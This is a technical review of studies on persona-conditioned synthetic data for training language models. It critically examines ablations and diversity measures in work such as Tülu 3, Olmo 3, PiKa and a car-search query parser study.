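Lambert and colleagues write that performance fell on all the targeted skills, including GSM8K, but their figures show a small rise on GSM8K. The drop in the average comes entirely from IFEval. The other eleven benchmarks had a net gain of 0.8 points, an average of less than 0.1 each. When they trained on the full mix with five different random seeds, the average ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the 1.5-point drop, though it could well explain a change of about a point on a single benchmark.

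The persona maths problems improved scores little for so much data. They made up about two thirds of the maths prompts in the mix, yet removing them lowered the MATH score by 1.4 points and did not lower the GSM8K score. Removing all the maths data lowered the scores by 8.0 points on MATH and 12.1 on GSM8K. The model could apparently learn nearly everything the persona problems offered from the remaining third, which came from two public datasets.

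The IFEval score fell so far partly because the persona set, with 29,980 examples, was the only one in the SFT mix made specifically for precise instructions, and it used the benchmark's own 25 types of constraint. To test whether the skill carried over to other constraints, Lambert and colleagues wrote IFEval-OOD, which has 52 new ones, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. The model trained with persona data scored 17.6 per cent, and the model trained without it scored 18.0. They conclude that their choice of data had overfitted to IFEval.

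The ablation measures the value of these datasets as a whole, because removing them also removed their tasks, their constraints and nearly a third of the training examples. Lambert and colleagues had no control dataset generated without personas, so the effect of the personas themselves is unknown. Without personas, GPT-4o might have repeated itself badly, or the hand-written examples and the 25 constraints might have supplied enough variety.

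### What Olmo 3 kept

Some of Tülu 3's persona data is still in use, though Tülu 3 is now two years old and its successors do far better on IFEval. In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, with a suite of training data called Dolci. Its two main versions are Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data for Think, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reproduces the list for Instruct. The table gives the number of prompts from each persona set. A dash means the set has no separate entry.

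| Persona set | Tülu 3 SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct SFT | Olmo 3 Instruct DPO | Olmo 3 Think 7B SFT | Olmo 3 Think DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder maths | 149,960 | 149,958 | 14,728 | – | 10,657 |
| Grade-school maths | 49,980 | 49,980 | 5,011 | – | 3,681 |
| Algebra | 20,000 | 19,999 | 2,025 | – | 1,417 |
| Python | 34,999 | 34,999 | 4,598 | – | 2,514 |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | – | 6,667 | 223,123 | 3,486 |

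Olmo 3 Instruct kept nearly all the examples in the maths and Python sets. This is only weak evidence that they help, since Ettinger and colleagues built the Instruct data by extending the earlier OLMo 2 mix, and the sets may have stayed because they were already there. For Think, they took the SFT maths and code prompts from newer collections with long worked reasoning. The old persona prompts appear only at the DPO stage, which pairs a large model's answer with a much smaller model's.

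Ettinger and colleagues used the Tülu 3 method to generate a new set of precise instructions for Think, more than seven times as large as the previous one. They took the personas from Nemotron-Personas, a collection from the chip company NVIDIA, instead of Persona Hub. A reasoning model wrote the responses, and programs discarded every response that broke a constraint.

They also tested this set by adding up to 100,000 of its examples to a base mix of 100,000 reasoning examples. IFEval rose from 35.7 to 70.4, and the average over nine benchmarks rose from 39.2 to 45.9, though HumanEval fell from 35.4 to 25.0. Real chat data from WildChat and OpenAssistant, added in the same way, raised IFEval to 48.8, so part of the gain probably comes from adding almost any data outside the narrow base mix. The rest again shows that training on examples of precise instructions improves precise instruction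 following. They still did not test a version of the set without personas.

### One expert-level request per persona

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue that open datasets contain too many easy requests, from which a model learns little beyond surface patterns. They use personas from Persona Hub because specialized personas led to harder prompts in early trials.

The pipeline first samples personas, discards the harmful ones and keeps the more complex. GPT-4o writes one knowledge-intensive request for each persona, and each persona is used only once. A filter keeps only challenging, safe and informative requests. GPT-4o then answers each request several times, with some randomness so that the answers differ (an analysis of 5,000 prompts covers five answers to each). A reward model, trained to predict how much people would like a response, scores the answers. The best answer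 goes into the SFT data, and the best and worst form a pair in the preference data.

The resulting requests are long and have many parts. One is about how sanctions and oil prices affected the Russian economy in 2015, what this did to inflation and food prices, and what would follow from mass withdrawals from banks. GPT-4o gave PiKa's prompts an average difficulty of 7.39 out of 10, against 2.65 for the Magpie-Pro dataset, which includes a request for a poem about the beauty of the ocean. But some PiKa prompts don't require expertise, such as one about the causes of eye twitching, along with treatment, prevention, rare cases and surgery. Some of the measured difficulty may therefore come from joining several ordinary questions.

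### Two ways to count a win

Yin and colleagues compare models mainly on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests based on real use. For each request, a judge, here GPT-4o, compares the tested model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo and picks the better one. The raw win rate (WR) is the percentage of requests on which the judge picks the tested model's answer.

Judges of this kind tend to favour longer answers, so a model can raise its WR by writing more. The length-controlled win rate (LC) corrects for this with a statistical model fitted to the judge's choices. In simplified form,

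log(w / (1 − w)) = a + b·L + c

Here w is the probability that the model wins on a given request, a is its general advantage over GPT-4 Turbo, L is how much longer its answer is, b is the effect of length on the judge, and c adjusts for the particular request. LC is the average of w over all requests with L set to zero, so it estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. When longer answers win more often, LC is usually lower than WR for models that write more than GPT-4 Turbo and higher for models that write less.

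### Thirty thousand examples against three hundred thousand

Magpie-Pro is the strongest competing dataset in the comparison. Its creators used no personas. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model wrote both the request and the answer. Yin and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama-3-8B, on each dataset. Arena-Hard is another set of requests, with 500 harder ones, and is scored by raw win rate against an older GPT-4.

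| Training data | Examples | LC (%) | WR (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa | 30,000 | 32.82 | 30.56 | 33.5 |
| Magpie-Pro | 300,000 | 24.06 | 28.60 | 23.9 |
| WildChat | 652,000 | 14.75 | 8.43 | 11.7 |
| Meta's own data (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | over 10 million | 28.36 | 27.93 | 24.5 |

PiKa leads Magpie-Pro by nearly 9 points on LC and nearly 10 on Arena-Hard, with a tenth of the data. Its lead on WR is only 2 points, which is within the uncertainty, since each rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5. Magpie-Pro's model writes longer answers (2,461 characters on average, against 1,927), which is why the length correction lowers its score so much. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Magpie-Pro has the higher WR, at 28.54 against 27.55, but PiKa leads on LC with every judge.

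Preference training on another 30,000 PiKa examples raised the Arena-Hard score to 43.7, compared with 33.3 for Magpie-Pro with its own preference data. The PiKa model did not show similar gains on six fixed-answer benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths. It averaged 63.5, about the same as Magpie-Pro (63.2) and below Meta's version (67.4). PiKa contains no maths or coding data, which probably explains part of the gap to Meta's model.

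Much of PiKa's lead depends on the model that wrote the answers. Yin and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the generator of Magpie-Pro, and trained on 10,000 examples. LC fell from 31.01 to 14.59 and WR from 30.32 to 16.27, slightly below the scores for an equal amount of Magpie-Pro data (15.42 and 16.89). The prompts were just as difficult, but GPT-4o rated the quality of the answers at only 7.01 out of 10, compared with 9.57 for its own. Hard prompts evidently help little unless the generator can answer them well. Because PiKa and Magpie-Pro also differ in their answers, comparing them cannot isolate what personas contribute.

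### Difficulty or variety

The more direct test is an ablation within PiKa, with 10,000 examples in each version. One version has no personas, and three have personas at increasing levels of difficulty.

| Version | Difficulty (1–10) | LC (%) | WR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.11 | 13.84 | 15.53 |
| Persona, low difficulty | 2.91 | 21.86 | 14.95 |
| Persona, middle difficulty | 3.64 | 24.36 | 17.84 |
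| Persona, expert (standard PiKa) | 7.39 | 31.01 | 30.32 |

The LC score is more than twice as high with expert personas (31.01) as without personas (13.84), but personas alone may not explain the difference. The expert version is also far more difficult and, as an appendix to the paper shows, far less repetitive.

Yin and colleagues measure repetition by the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour in the dataset. They represent every prompt as a vector e and compute

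MND(i) = min over j ≠ i of ‖e(i) − e(j)‖

where MND stands for minimum neighbour distance. The average was 0.497 for the expert prompts and 0.0234 for those without personas. If the vectors have length 1, as is usual for the embedding model in question, a distance d corresponds to an embedding similarity of 1 − d²/2. The two averages then correspond to similarities of about 0.88 and 0.9997. Without a persona, a typical prompt had an almost exact copy somewhere in the set.

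The version without personas is therefore a weak baseline. Comparing against it shows only that something in the generating prompt has to vary. The comparison also doesn't support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that difficulty is insufficient without personas, because the prompts generated without personas were easy.

A model produced the middle-difficulty version by rewriting each expert prompt to be easier while keeping its topic. A second rewrite produced the low-difficulty version, and new answers were generated after each rewrite. Because the easier versions keep the topics that the personas introduced, the low-difficulty version probably differs greatly in variety from the version without personas, though the two are about equally difficult. However, no neighbour distance is given for the rewritten prompts, and simplifying them may have made some of them more alike.

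This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of variety, but the two win rates give different results. The persona version scores 8 points higher on LC and 0.6 points lower on WR. The WR difference is effectively a tie, because the standard deviation at this level is about 1.2.

The disagreement probably comes from answer length. The persona model's LC is well above its WR, which suggests its answers were shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, while the other model's LC is below its WR, which suggests longer answers. A model trained on very simple questions would learn to answer briefly, and the judge would score it lower for that. LC seems the fairer measure here because the brevity comes from the rewriting, not the personas. But the correction adds 7 points to a score of 15, so the evidence for variety depends heavily on how well the fitted model captures the effect of length on the judge's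 scores.

The evidence for difficulty doesn't have this problem. From the low to the expert version, LC rises by 9 points and WR by 15, with the topics held roughly constant. Three different samples of 10,000 expert examples gave LC scores between 30.09 and 31.01, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The table uses the highest of the three scores. But harder prompts also get longer and more detailed answers, and the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the question from that of the answer.

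How much of the total gain comes from variety depends on the measure. On LC, the best version scores 17 points higher than the worst. Personas at roughly equal difficulty account for 8 of those points, and difficulty for the other 9. On WR, difficulty accounts for the entire gain.

Wider spread cannot explain PiKa's lead over Magpie-Pro either, at least as measured by neighbour distance. Magpie-Pro's prompts are on average further from their nearest neighbours (0.598) than PiKa's (0.497), though Yin and colleagues call the two comparable. Neighbour distance also tends to shrink as a dataset grows, because each prompt has more chances of a close neighbour. If Yin and colleagues measured all 300,000 of Magpie-Pro's prompts, its real advantage in spread is larger than the difference between these averages.

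However, neighbour distance measures redundancy and gives little information about range. A set of 5,000 very different prompts, each included twice, would score zero. A set confined to medicine could score well if no two of its questions were alike.

PiKa's range of personas is somewhat academic. Medicine accounts for 16.0 per cent of them, biology for 13.3, history for 12.5 and a general category for 36.3. (The shares of all the listed domains add up to more than 100 per cent, so some personas may count towards two domains.) Music, film, art and literature, all common themes in Persona Hub, are not among the main domains. Selecting complex personas may have removed many that would ask about these subjects, although some could be in the general category.

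The ablation also leaves out one of the four combinations needed to separate the effect of personas from that of difficulty.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | LC 13.84, WR 15.53 | Not tested |
| Persona | LC 21.86, WR 14.95 | LC 31.01, WR 30.32 |

The missing experiment would be simple to run. GPT-4o could write 10,000 expert-level questions from a long list of specialized topics, without personas, and the rest of the pipeline could stay the same. If a model trained on them also reached an LC of about 31, personas would be convenient but not necessary for getting hard and varied prompts.

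## A test of whether persona detail makes text more varied

Ge and colleagues asked for personas as specific as possible, and Yin and colleagues kept the more complex ones for PiKa. In *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested whether such detail makes generated text more varied. They call a full Persona Hub description a fine-grained persona and its short form a coarse one. They conclude that personas make the wording more varied, particularly with larger models, but that coarse personas work about as well as fine-grained ones.

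### Five measures of repetition

Kambhatla and colleagues measured lexical diversity, or variety in wording, with five scores. One is the compression ratio, which is the size of a set of texts divided by its size after compression by a program such as gzip. The program replaces repeated text with a short pointer to an earlier occurrence, so repetitive texts shrink more and have a higher ratio. A second version compresses only the sequence of parts of speech. "Write a poem" and "draw a horse" are both a verb, an article and a noun, so this version detects sentence patterns that recur with different words.

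N-gram diversity counts runs of consecutive words. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of runs that are different from each other and adds the four shares:

NDS = Σ (different n-grams / all n-grams), for n = 1 to 4

The maximum total score is 4, which occurs when no word is repeated. The requests "write a poem about rain" and "write a poem about snow" together have ten words, six of them different, and a total score of 2.64. "Write a poem about rain" and "compose some verses on rainfall" score 4, although they ask for the same thing.

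Self-repetition measures how often longer runs of words from one text also occur in the others. The homogenization score is the average similarity between texts according to BERTScore. BERTScore represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, and matches each word in one text with the closest word in the other. Of the five scores, the homogenization score comes closest to measuring meaning.

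### Prompts from personas and prompts from people

First, Kambhatla and colleagues scored the user prompts from Persona Hub and the precise instructions from Tülu 3, and compared them with two human-written instruction sets, Dolly and No Robots. An arrow shows the direction of greater variety.

| Prompts | Compression ratio ↓ | Parts of speech ↓ | N-gram diversity ↑ | Self-repetition ↓ | Homogenization ↓ |
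|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (human) | 2.58 | 5.84 | 2.33 | 2.95 | 0.55 |
| No Robots (human) | 2.47 | 5.13 | 2.44 | 4.10 | 0.54 |
| Persona Hub | 2.84 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 5.73 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 | 3.20 | 6.30 | 1.51 | 6.96 | 0.59 |

Both persona-based sets score as less varied than both human sets on all five measures. Tülu 3's constraints probably explain part of its low score, since about 1,200 instructions share each type of constraint and phrases such as "in exactly three paragraphs" are bound to recur. But Persona Hub's prompts have no built-in constraints, and they also score below the human sets.

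In this comparison, the prompts that models wrote with personas were still less varied than human ones. The comparison does not show whether personas increased variety, because it did not include prompts that the same models wrote without them. PiKa's version without personas produced near-identical prompts, which suggests that such a set might have scored far worse.

The sets may also differ in size and prompt length, which both affect these scores. As a set grows, common phrases recur more often, so n-gram diversity tends to fall. Kambhatla and colleagues do not say whether they compared equal numbers of prompts. Dolly has about 15,000 examples and No Robots has 10,000, while Tencent released 50,000 Persona Hub prompts.

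### A hundred prompts and a hundred personas

The second experiment has a no-persona control, but it tests answers instead of prompts. Kambhatla and colleagues took 100 prompts from Dolly's creative-writing section and 100 personas from Persona Hub. They made the coarse personas by keeping only the first clause of each description, so "A PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager".

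They then had two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3, answer every prompt from the perspective of every persona. That makes 10,000 answers for each type of persona (the paper gives 100,000, apparently by mistake). To score the answers, they paired each prompt with a random persona and measured the resulting 100 answers as a set. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the scores, but used only three repetitions for BERTScore, which is slow to compute. In the control, each model answered each prompt once without a persona.

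They also ran every condition with a word limit, because models tend to write longer answers than people do. The limit for each prompt was the length of its human answer in Dolly, rounded up to the nearest ten words.

| Answers | Compression ratio ↓ | Parts of speech ↓ | N-gram diversity ↑ | Self-repetition ↓ | Homogenization ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.51 | 4.91 | 3.03 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
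| **Llama-3.3-70B** | | | | | |
| No persona | 2.77 | 5.73 | 2.87 | 1.89 | 0.57 |
| Coarse persona | 2.71 | 5.41 | 2.85 | 2.39 | 0.58 |
| Fine-grained persona | 2.71 | 5.38 | 2.84 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.57 | 5.16 | 3.08 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.06 | 3.09 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Fine-grained persona, word limit | 2.51 | 5.04 | 3.08 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | | | | | |
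| No persona | 2.36 | 5.50 | 3.15 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Coarse persona | 2.30 | 5.01 | 3.23 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fine-grained persona | 2.27 | 4.90 | 3.26 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| No persona, word limit | 2.29 | 4.95 | 3.32 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Coarse persona, word limit | 2.24 | 4.78 | 3.37 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Fine-grained persona, word limit | 2.20 | 4.71 | 3.38 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

With Llama, fine-grained and coarse personas score almost the same. With DeepSeek, the added detail helps a little on three measures. Without a word limit, coarse personas produce between two thirds and four fifths of the improvement that fine-grained ones do. The parts-of-speech scores of 4.90 and 5.01 differ by more than three times their standard deviation across pairings, so the difference is probably not just due to how prompts and personas were matched. But it is small given how many more words the fine-grained personas contain.

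Personas of either kind have a less consistent effect than the study's conclusion suggests. Without a limit, they improve four of DeepSeek's five scores but only two of Llama's, both for compression. Llama's n-gram diversity falls slightly, and its self-repetition rises from 1.89 to 2.50 with fine-grained personas. This may be because answers in character share stock openings, such as "As a PR manager".

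The evidence that larger models benefit more is also weak. In the study's appendix, fine-grained personas lowered the compression ratio by 0.12 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.14 for the 8-billion-parameter one, but by only 0.06 for the 70-billion-parameter one and 0.09 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was the only one of the four whose self-repetition fell, but it comes from a different developer than the other three, so the cause may be its training rather than its size.

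### The effect of length

A word limit alone often improved the scores at least as much as a persona did. DeepSeek's n-gram diversity was 3.15 with neither, 3.26 with a fine-grained persona and 3.32 with the limit. With Llama, the limit gave better scores than the persona on all five measures.

Most of these scores improve automatically when texts get shorter, so this does not make a word limit a simple substitute for personas. A 300-word answer has to repeat words like "the" and "of", while a 20-word answer can easily have no repeated words. Longer answers also contain more repeated stretches that a compression program can replace, and more phrases that might occur in another answer. If a developer cut every answer in half, the scores would probably improve even though the dataset contained fewer ideas.

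The fairest comparison is therefore between answers with the same word limit. Among these, fine-grained personas raise DeepSeek's n-gram diversity from 3.32 to 3.38 and leave Llama's at 3.08. They lower the compression ratio by 0.09 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for Llama. Answers with and without a persona may still differ in length, because the limit is only a maximum. Trimming all answers to the same number of words before scoring would be a better control.

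Personas also made the answers more uniform in length. DeepSeek's varied most without a persona, less with a coarse one and least with a fine-grained one. Kambhatla and colleagues also expected detailed personas to produce a wider range of reading levels. The range was somewhat wider than with coarse personas, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Personas can make utterance lengths more varied if they specify how much each person says. *Generating Diverse Personas for User Simulators to Test Interview Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes simulated users who answered an interviewer's questions about travel or sweets. When the developers varied how elaborately the users spoke, the standard deviation of utterance length rose from 7.0 to 18.2 in the travel interviews and from 8.0 to 17.7 in the sweets interviews.

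### Wording and content

Four of the five scores measure wording or sentence patterns, so they can miss a change in content. In one printed example, DeepSeek had to imagine that aliens had given it the ability to solve any problem on Earth. Without a persona, it chose disease, hunger and climate change. As "an academic", it chose climate change, poverty and disease, and included peer review. As an academic who specializes in the clothing of particular periods, it chose the fashion industry and proposed reviving old dyeing methods. The detailed persona changed the subject of the answer, which matters more for a dataset's coverage than a change in phrasing.

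In another example, persona detail changed the answer much less. Asked about day trips near San Francisco, DeepSeek recommended Napa Valley and Muir Woods whether it answered with no persona, as a PR manager, or as a PR manager for influencers. The last answer also included Big Sur and advice about what would look good in a video.

Kambhatla and colleagues checked content more systematically by comparing DeepSeek's answers to the same prompt with a coarse and a fine-grained persona. The average embedding similarity was 0.79, which they interpret as a high overlap in content. But the answers could still differ in meaningful ways, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a typical similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because similarity scores depend on the embedding model.

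Longer prompts tended to produce more similar answers (a rank correlation of 0.36). A correlation of this size supports only a moderate tendency, not Kambhatla and colleagues' stronger claim that detailed prompts override the persona. The tendency is consistent with Ge and colleagues' finding that personas changed maths problems less once the prompt had fixed the topic.

Random pairing may also have made the personas less useful. Expertise in historical clothing adds little to an answer about day trips, for example. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that some personas suit only some prompts, and they chose creative-writing prompts to reduce this problem. In Persona Hub and Tülu 3, the generator instead writes a request to suit the persona, so it can use details that would be irrelevant to a randomly paired prompt.

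### Choosing personas as a set

Several newer studies found larger gains. In the interview simulations, replacing the seed personas with model-generated ones raised the proportion of content words that were distinct from 0.106 to 0.122 for travel and from 0.109 to 0.133 for sweets. *Persona Generators* (2026) reports that persona sets evolved by a search procedure produced more varied open-ended text. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that, in datasets of harmful content, texts generated with personas were more diverse than those generated without them on nearly every measure.

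The most informative of the newer studies is by Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, who examined how to choose a small set of personas that leads to varied answers. They started with 997 personas that came originally from Persona Hub and chose five at a time. One method looks for the set S with the greatest minimum distance between any two personas:

maximize over S: min d(p, q), for p ≠ q in S

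Here d is the distance between the embeddings of two personas. Another method selects five personas to represent the pool, so that 90 per cent of it lies as close as possible to one of them. Moon and colleagues also had a model repeatedly rewrite the most isolated personas and keep new ones that were even further from the rest, then chose five from this evolved pool. None of these methods uses the personas' answers.

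In the main test, Gemma-4-31B generated unusual uses for seven everyday objects, such as a tin can. Each condition produced 25 uses per object. Without personas, the model answered the same prompt five times, and with personas it answered once as each of five personas. The table gives the average distance between the embeddings of valid uses, the volume those embeddings enclose after they are rescaled to even out the directions in which they vary, and the number of categories of use divided by the number of valid uses.

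| Condition | Valid (%) | Average distance | Volume | Categories per valid use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 98.4 | 0.188 | 1.42 | 0.288 |
| Gibberish instead of a persona | 69.3 | 0.233 | 3.14 | 0.384 |
| Random personas | 99.3 | 0.202 | 1.54 | 0.331 |
| Most widely separated personas | 98.6 | 0.202 | 1.96 | 0.357 |
| Evolved personas | 98.5 | 0.214 | 2.53 | 0.431 |
| Creativity prompt, no persona | 96.8 | 0.179 | 5.15 | 0.503 |
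| Creativity prompt, evolved personas | 97.9 | 0.197 | 6.11 | 0.580 |

Random personas modestly increase all three measures of variety, and evolved personas increase them more. But gibberish of the same length as a persona produces a greater average distance and volume than evolved personas do, even though only valid uses count. A higher distance is therefore not evidence that the model used the description of a person.

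The number of categories per object is better evidence that persona detail made the text more varied. With gibberish, only about 17 of the 25 uses were valid, so 0.384 categories per use comes to roughly 7 categories per object, the same as with no persona. The number was about 8 with random personas and about 11 with evolved ones. The creativity prompt led to about 12 without any persona, but a model rated those uses less useful (3.38 out of 5, against 4.30 for the plain prompt). Adding evolved personas to that prompt raised the number to about 14, so personas still helped when the instruction was already good.

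Distance can be a misleading measure of variety. On the three objects for which Moon and colleagues had human answers, people's uses were less varied than those of the model without a persona when measured by average distance (0.149 compared with 0.195), but far more varied when measured by categories per use (0.739 compared with 0.284). The human answers may have been phrased more simply, which would bring their embeddings closer together.

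Greater distance between personas does not guarantee greater distance between answers. Across 14 ways of choosing personas, the correlation between persona distance and answer distance was 0.40 for the object task, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.19 to 0.78, and 0.55 for a set of open-ended chat requests. In more direct comparisons, however, switching from a representative set of personas to a widely separated one increased the distance between answers in all 12 cases.

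A widely separated set represents the pool poorly. At the radius where the representative set covered 90 per cent of the 997 personas, the widely separated set covered 0.5 per cent and the evolved set 0.2 per cent. Five such personas may be useful for brainstorming, but a developer who wants the requests of ordinary users would miss most of them.

### Why the results differ

The results differ mainly because of how much the prompts already vary without personas. Kambhatla and colleagues measured answers to 100 different prompts. A poem, a travel tip and a story about aliens already differ in subject, so personas could add little except variety in wording. The homogenization score barely changed when they added personas.

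Moon and colleagues instead measured many answers to the same prompt. On the open-ended chat requests, 50 answers without a persona had an average similarity of 0.946, and the effective number of different answers was only 1.39. Five random personas raised that number to 2.17, and five evolved ones raised it to 2.81. But the gain depends on the task and the choice of personas. When the model had to name ten unrelated nouns, random personas barely changed the score (89.15, versus 89.13 without personas), while widely separated and evolved personas raised it more.

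A developer who repeats "create a math problem" a million times is working much as Moon and colleagues did, and can expect personas to add more variety than Kambhatla and colleagues found. If the prompts are already varied and the developer only wants varied answers, the results from Kambhatla and colleagues are a better guide, and the gain is likely to be small.

Neither study shows how detailed personas should be when they are the only thing that varies. Shortening 100 personas loses little because nearly all the short forms are still different. In a large collection, many descriptions would shorten to the same words, such as "a PR manager" or "an academic". If a million detailed personas shortened to 10,000 distinct ones, each short persona would appear 100 times on average, and the maximum variety that the choice of persona could add would fall from about 20 bits to about 13. A large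 collection may therefore need detail that makes little difference among 100 personas, provided the generator uses it.

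## Car-search queries: persona prompts checked against real traffic

Developers have less freedom when they need a query for one particular search than when they use a persona only as the seed of a request. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) studied the first case in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?* with Autotrader UK, a large car-buying website.

They wanted to train a parser, a small model that converts a typed query into settings for the site's 47 search fields. For example, it should convert "automatic Ford Fiesta under £8,000" into a gearbox type, make, model and maximum price. They call such a set of settings an intent. They took intents from Autotrader's search data, had generators write a query for each, and trained the parser to recover the intent from the query. A query that doesn't match its intent is therefore a mislabelled training example, even if it sounds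 natural.

### Four ways to vary a query

Six generators, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote 118,098 queries using nine types of prompt. Each generator received the same intents with all nine types, so no type had easier searches than another. The plain prompt contained only the intent and a request for a faithful query. The others added one or more of four kinds of conditioning:

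- Personality prompts set each of the "Big Five" traits to high, low or neutral and add a short instruction on wording for each trait that isn't neutral. Agreeableness affects politeness, for instance, and neuroticism affects hesitancy.
- Adjective prompts suggest words such as "sleek" or "affordable", which the generator may use if they fit the search.
- Syntax prompts ask for a certain form, such as a noun phrase, a string of keywords, a question or a command, and give two examples.
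- Demographic prompts name a place in the UK and list 3 to 15 characteristics of people in a postcode area there, such as age band, income and shopping habits. The generator has to write as a person with these characteristics.

Only the demographic prompts contain a persona in the usual sense. The personality prompts mostly tell the generator how to write. Ventirozos and colleagues tested every combination of personality, adjectives and syntax, but they tested demographics on their own because they expected the combined prompts to be too crowded.

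### Annotated queries and live ones

Nine annotators produced 1,214 query-intent pairs for testing the parsers. For 1,058 of these, GPT-5.2 turned an intent into a short description of a shopper, and an annotator wrote a query to match the description. For the other 156, annotators wrote any query they liked and then selected the corresponding filters on the website.

Ventirozos and colleagues also collected 15,304 queries that people typed into the live site within a month. They used these mainly to judge how realistic the synthetic queries were, and did not test any parser on them.

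The live queries average 4.8 words, compared with 14.3 for the annotated queries and 17.6 for the synthetic ones. Nearly half of the live queries have at most two words, such as "BMW 330i". They are shorter partly because they express fewer settings. Counting only the 23 fields that the live search supports, they expressed 2.4 settings on average, while the synthetic queries had to express 5.1. A style instruction could not shorten a query to three words if the query still had to express five settings.

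### How accurate the parsers became

For each prompt type, Ventirozos and colleagues trained Flan-T5-Large, a small open model, on 10,910 queries, and repeated this three times with different samples. They measured accuracy on the annotated pairs by F1, which combines precision P, the share of returned settings that are correct, with recall R, the share of correct settings that the parser returns:

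F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If an intent has four settings and the parser returns five, three of them correct, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67, or 67 on the 0-to-100 scale used here.

F1 was lowest with the plain prompt, at 75.98, and highest with personality, adjectives and syntax combined, at 79.62. Personality added 1.73 points, adjectives 1.34 and syntax 0.76, each averaged over all combinations of the other two. All three effects are statistically significant.

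The gains from the three kinds of conditioning overlap, so every interaction between them is negative. Separately, they add 2.01, 1.72 and 0.93 points to the plain prompt's score, or 4.66 in total, but together they add only 3.64. The full combination is not significantly better than personality with adjectives (79.40) or an equally large mixture of queries from all nine prompt types (79.36). A developer could therefore mix several kinds of prompt without first finding the best one.

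Demographics alone reached 79.19, which is 3.21 points above the plain prompt and a larger gain than any of the other three achieved alone. Ventirozos and colleagues emphasize personality because it helped in four comparisons, whereas demographics were tested in only one. But the demographic prompts are the best test of personas here, and their result is encouraging. It is unknown whether demographics would still help when combined with the others.

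It is uncertain whether the content of the conditioning caused any of these gains, because each addition also made the prompt longer and there was no placebo prompt with irrelevant text of the same length. Prompt length could matter here, as answer length did in the study by Kambhatla and colleagues. Moon and colleagues found that even gibberish can make answers more varied.

The personality prompts made queries 3.4 words longer on average and widened their vocabulary, but left words such as "under" and "within" about as common as before. This suggests the prompts could help by training the parser on more ways of expressing the same settings.

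### Variety and closeness as predictors

Before annotating any test data, a developer would like to know which synthetic queries will work best. Ventirozos and colleagues compared parser accuracy with two kinds of measurement that need no annotated intents.

One kind is lexical diversity. Self-BLEU-4 measures how many runs of up to four words a query shares with other queries in the same set, so a lower score means more variety. The table gives averages over the six generators.

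The other kind is closeness to human queries. The embeddings x of a set of queries, scaled to length 1, form a cloud of points on a sphere. The researchers summarize each cloud by a distribution of the form

p(x) ∝ exp(κ μ·x)

where μ is the cloud's central direction and κ is how tightly the points gather around it. They then calculate how far the distribution for the synthetic queries diverges from that for the human ones. Because the summary contains only a centre and a spread, it can miss differences in detail, such as a missing group of rare requests.

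| Conditioning | Parser F1 ↑ | Self-BLEU-4 ↓ | Distance from description-based queries ↓ | Distance from live queries ↓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.98 | 0.591 | 321.4 | 902.2 |
| Syntax | 76.91 | 0.568 | 287.2 | 841.5 |
| Adjectives | 77.70 | 0.603 | 318.7 | 945.0 |
| Personality | 77.99 | 0.610 | 282.4 | 927.1 |
| Adjectives and syntax | 78.55 | 0.560 | 281.9 | 830.9 |
| Personality and syntax | 79.05 | 0.553 | 270.1 | 821.6 |
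| Demographics | 79.19 | 0.601 | 277.0 | 894.1 |
| Personality and adjectives | 79.40 | 0.605 | 279.5 | 928.7 |
| All except demographics | 79.62 | 0.550 | 264.6 | 812.5 |

Lexical diversity was a poor guide to accuracy, with a rank correlation of only about 0.2 between diversity and F1 in the table. Personality with adjectives ranks second in accuracy but eighth in diversity, while syntax alone ranks eighth in accuracy but fourth in diversity. Results also varied widely between the generators behind these averages. Combining personality, adjectives and syntax made Gemini's queries less repetitive (its score fell from 0.591 to 0.368) but made those of Qwen3, an open model, more repetitive (its score rose from 0.524 to 0.645).

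Distance from the 1,058 description-based queries predicted accuracy very well, with smaller distances going with higher F1 (rank correlation −0.917). However, these queries make up 87 per cent of the test set, so the result mainly shows that training queries should resemble the parser's test queries. Over all 1,214 annotated queries, the correlation was −0.800.

Distance from the live queries had a correlation of only −0.350 with accuracy on the annotated queries, which could easily be chance with nine prompt types. A parser trained on realistic queries might still do better on the live site, but Ventirozos and colleagues would need to annotate a sample of live queries to find out.

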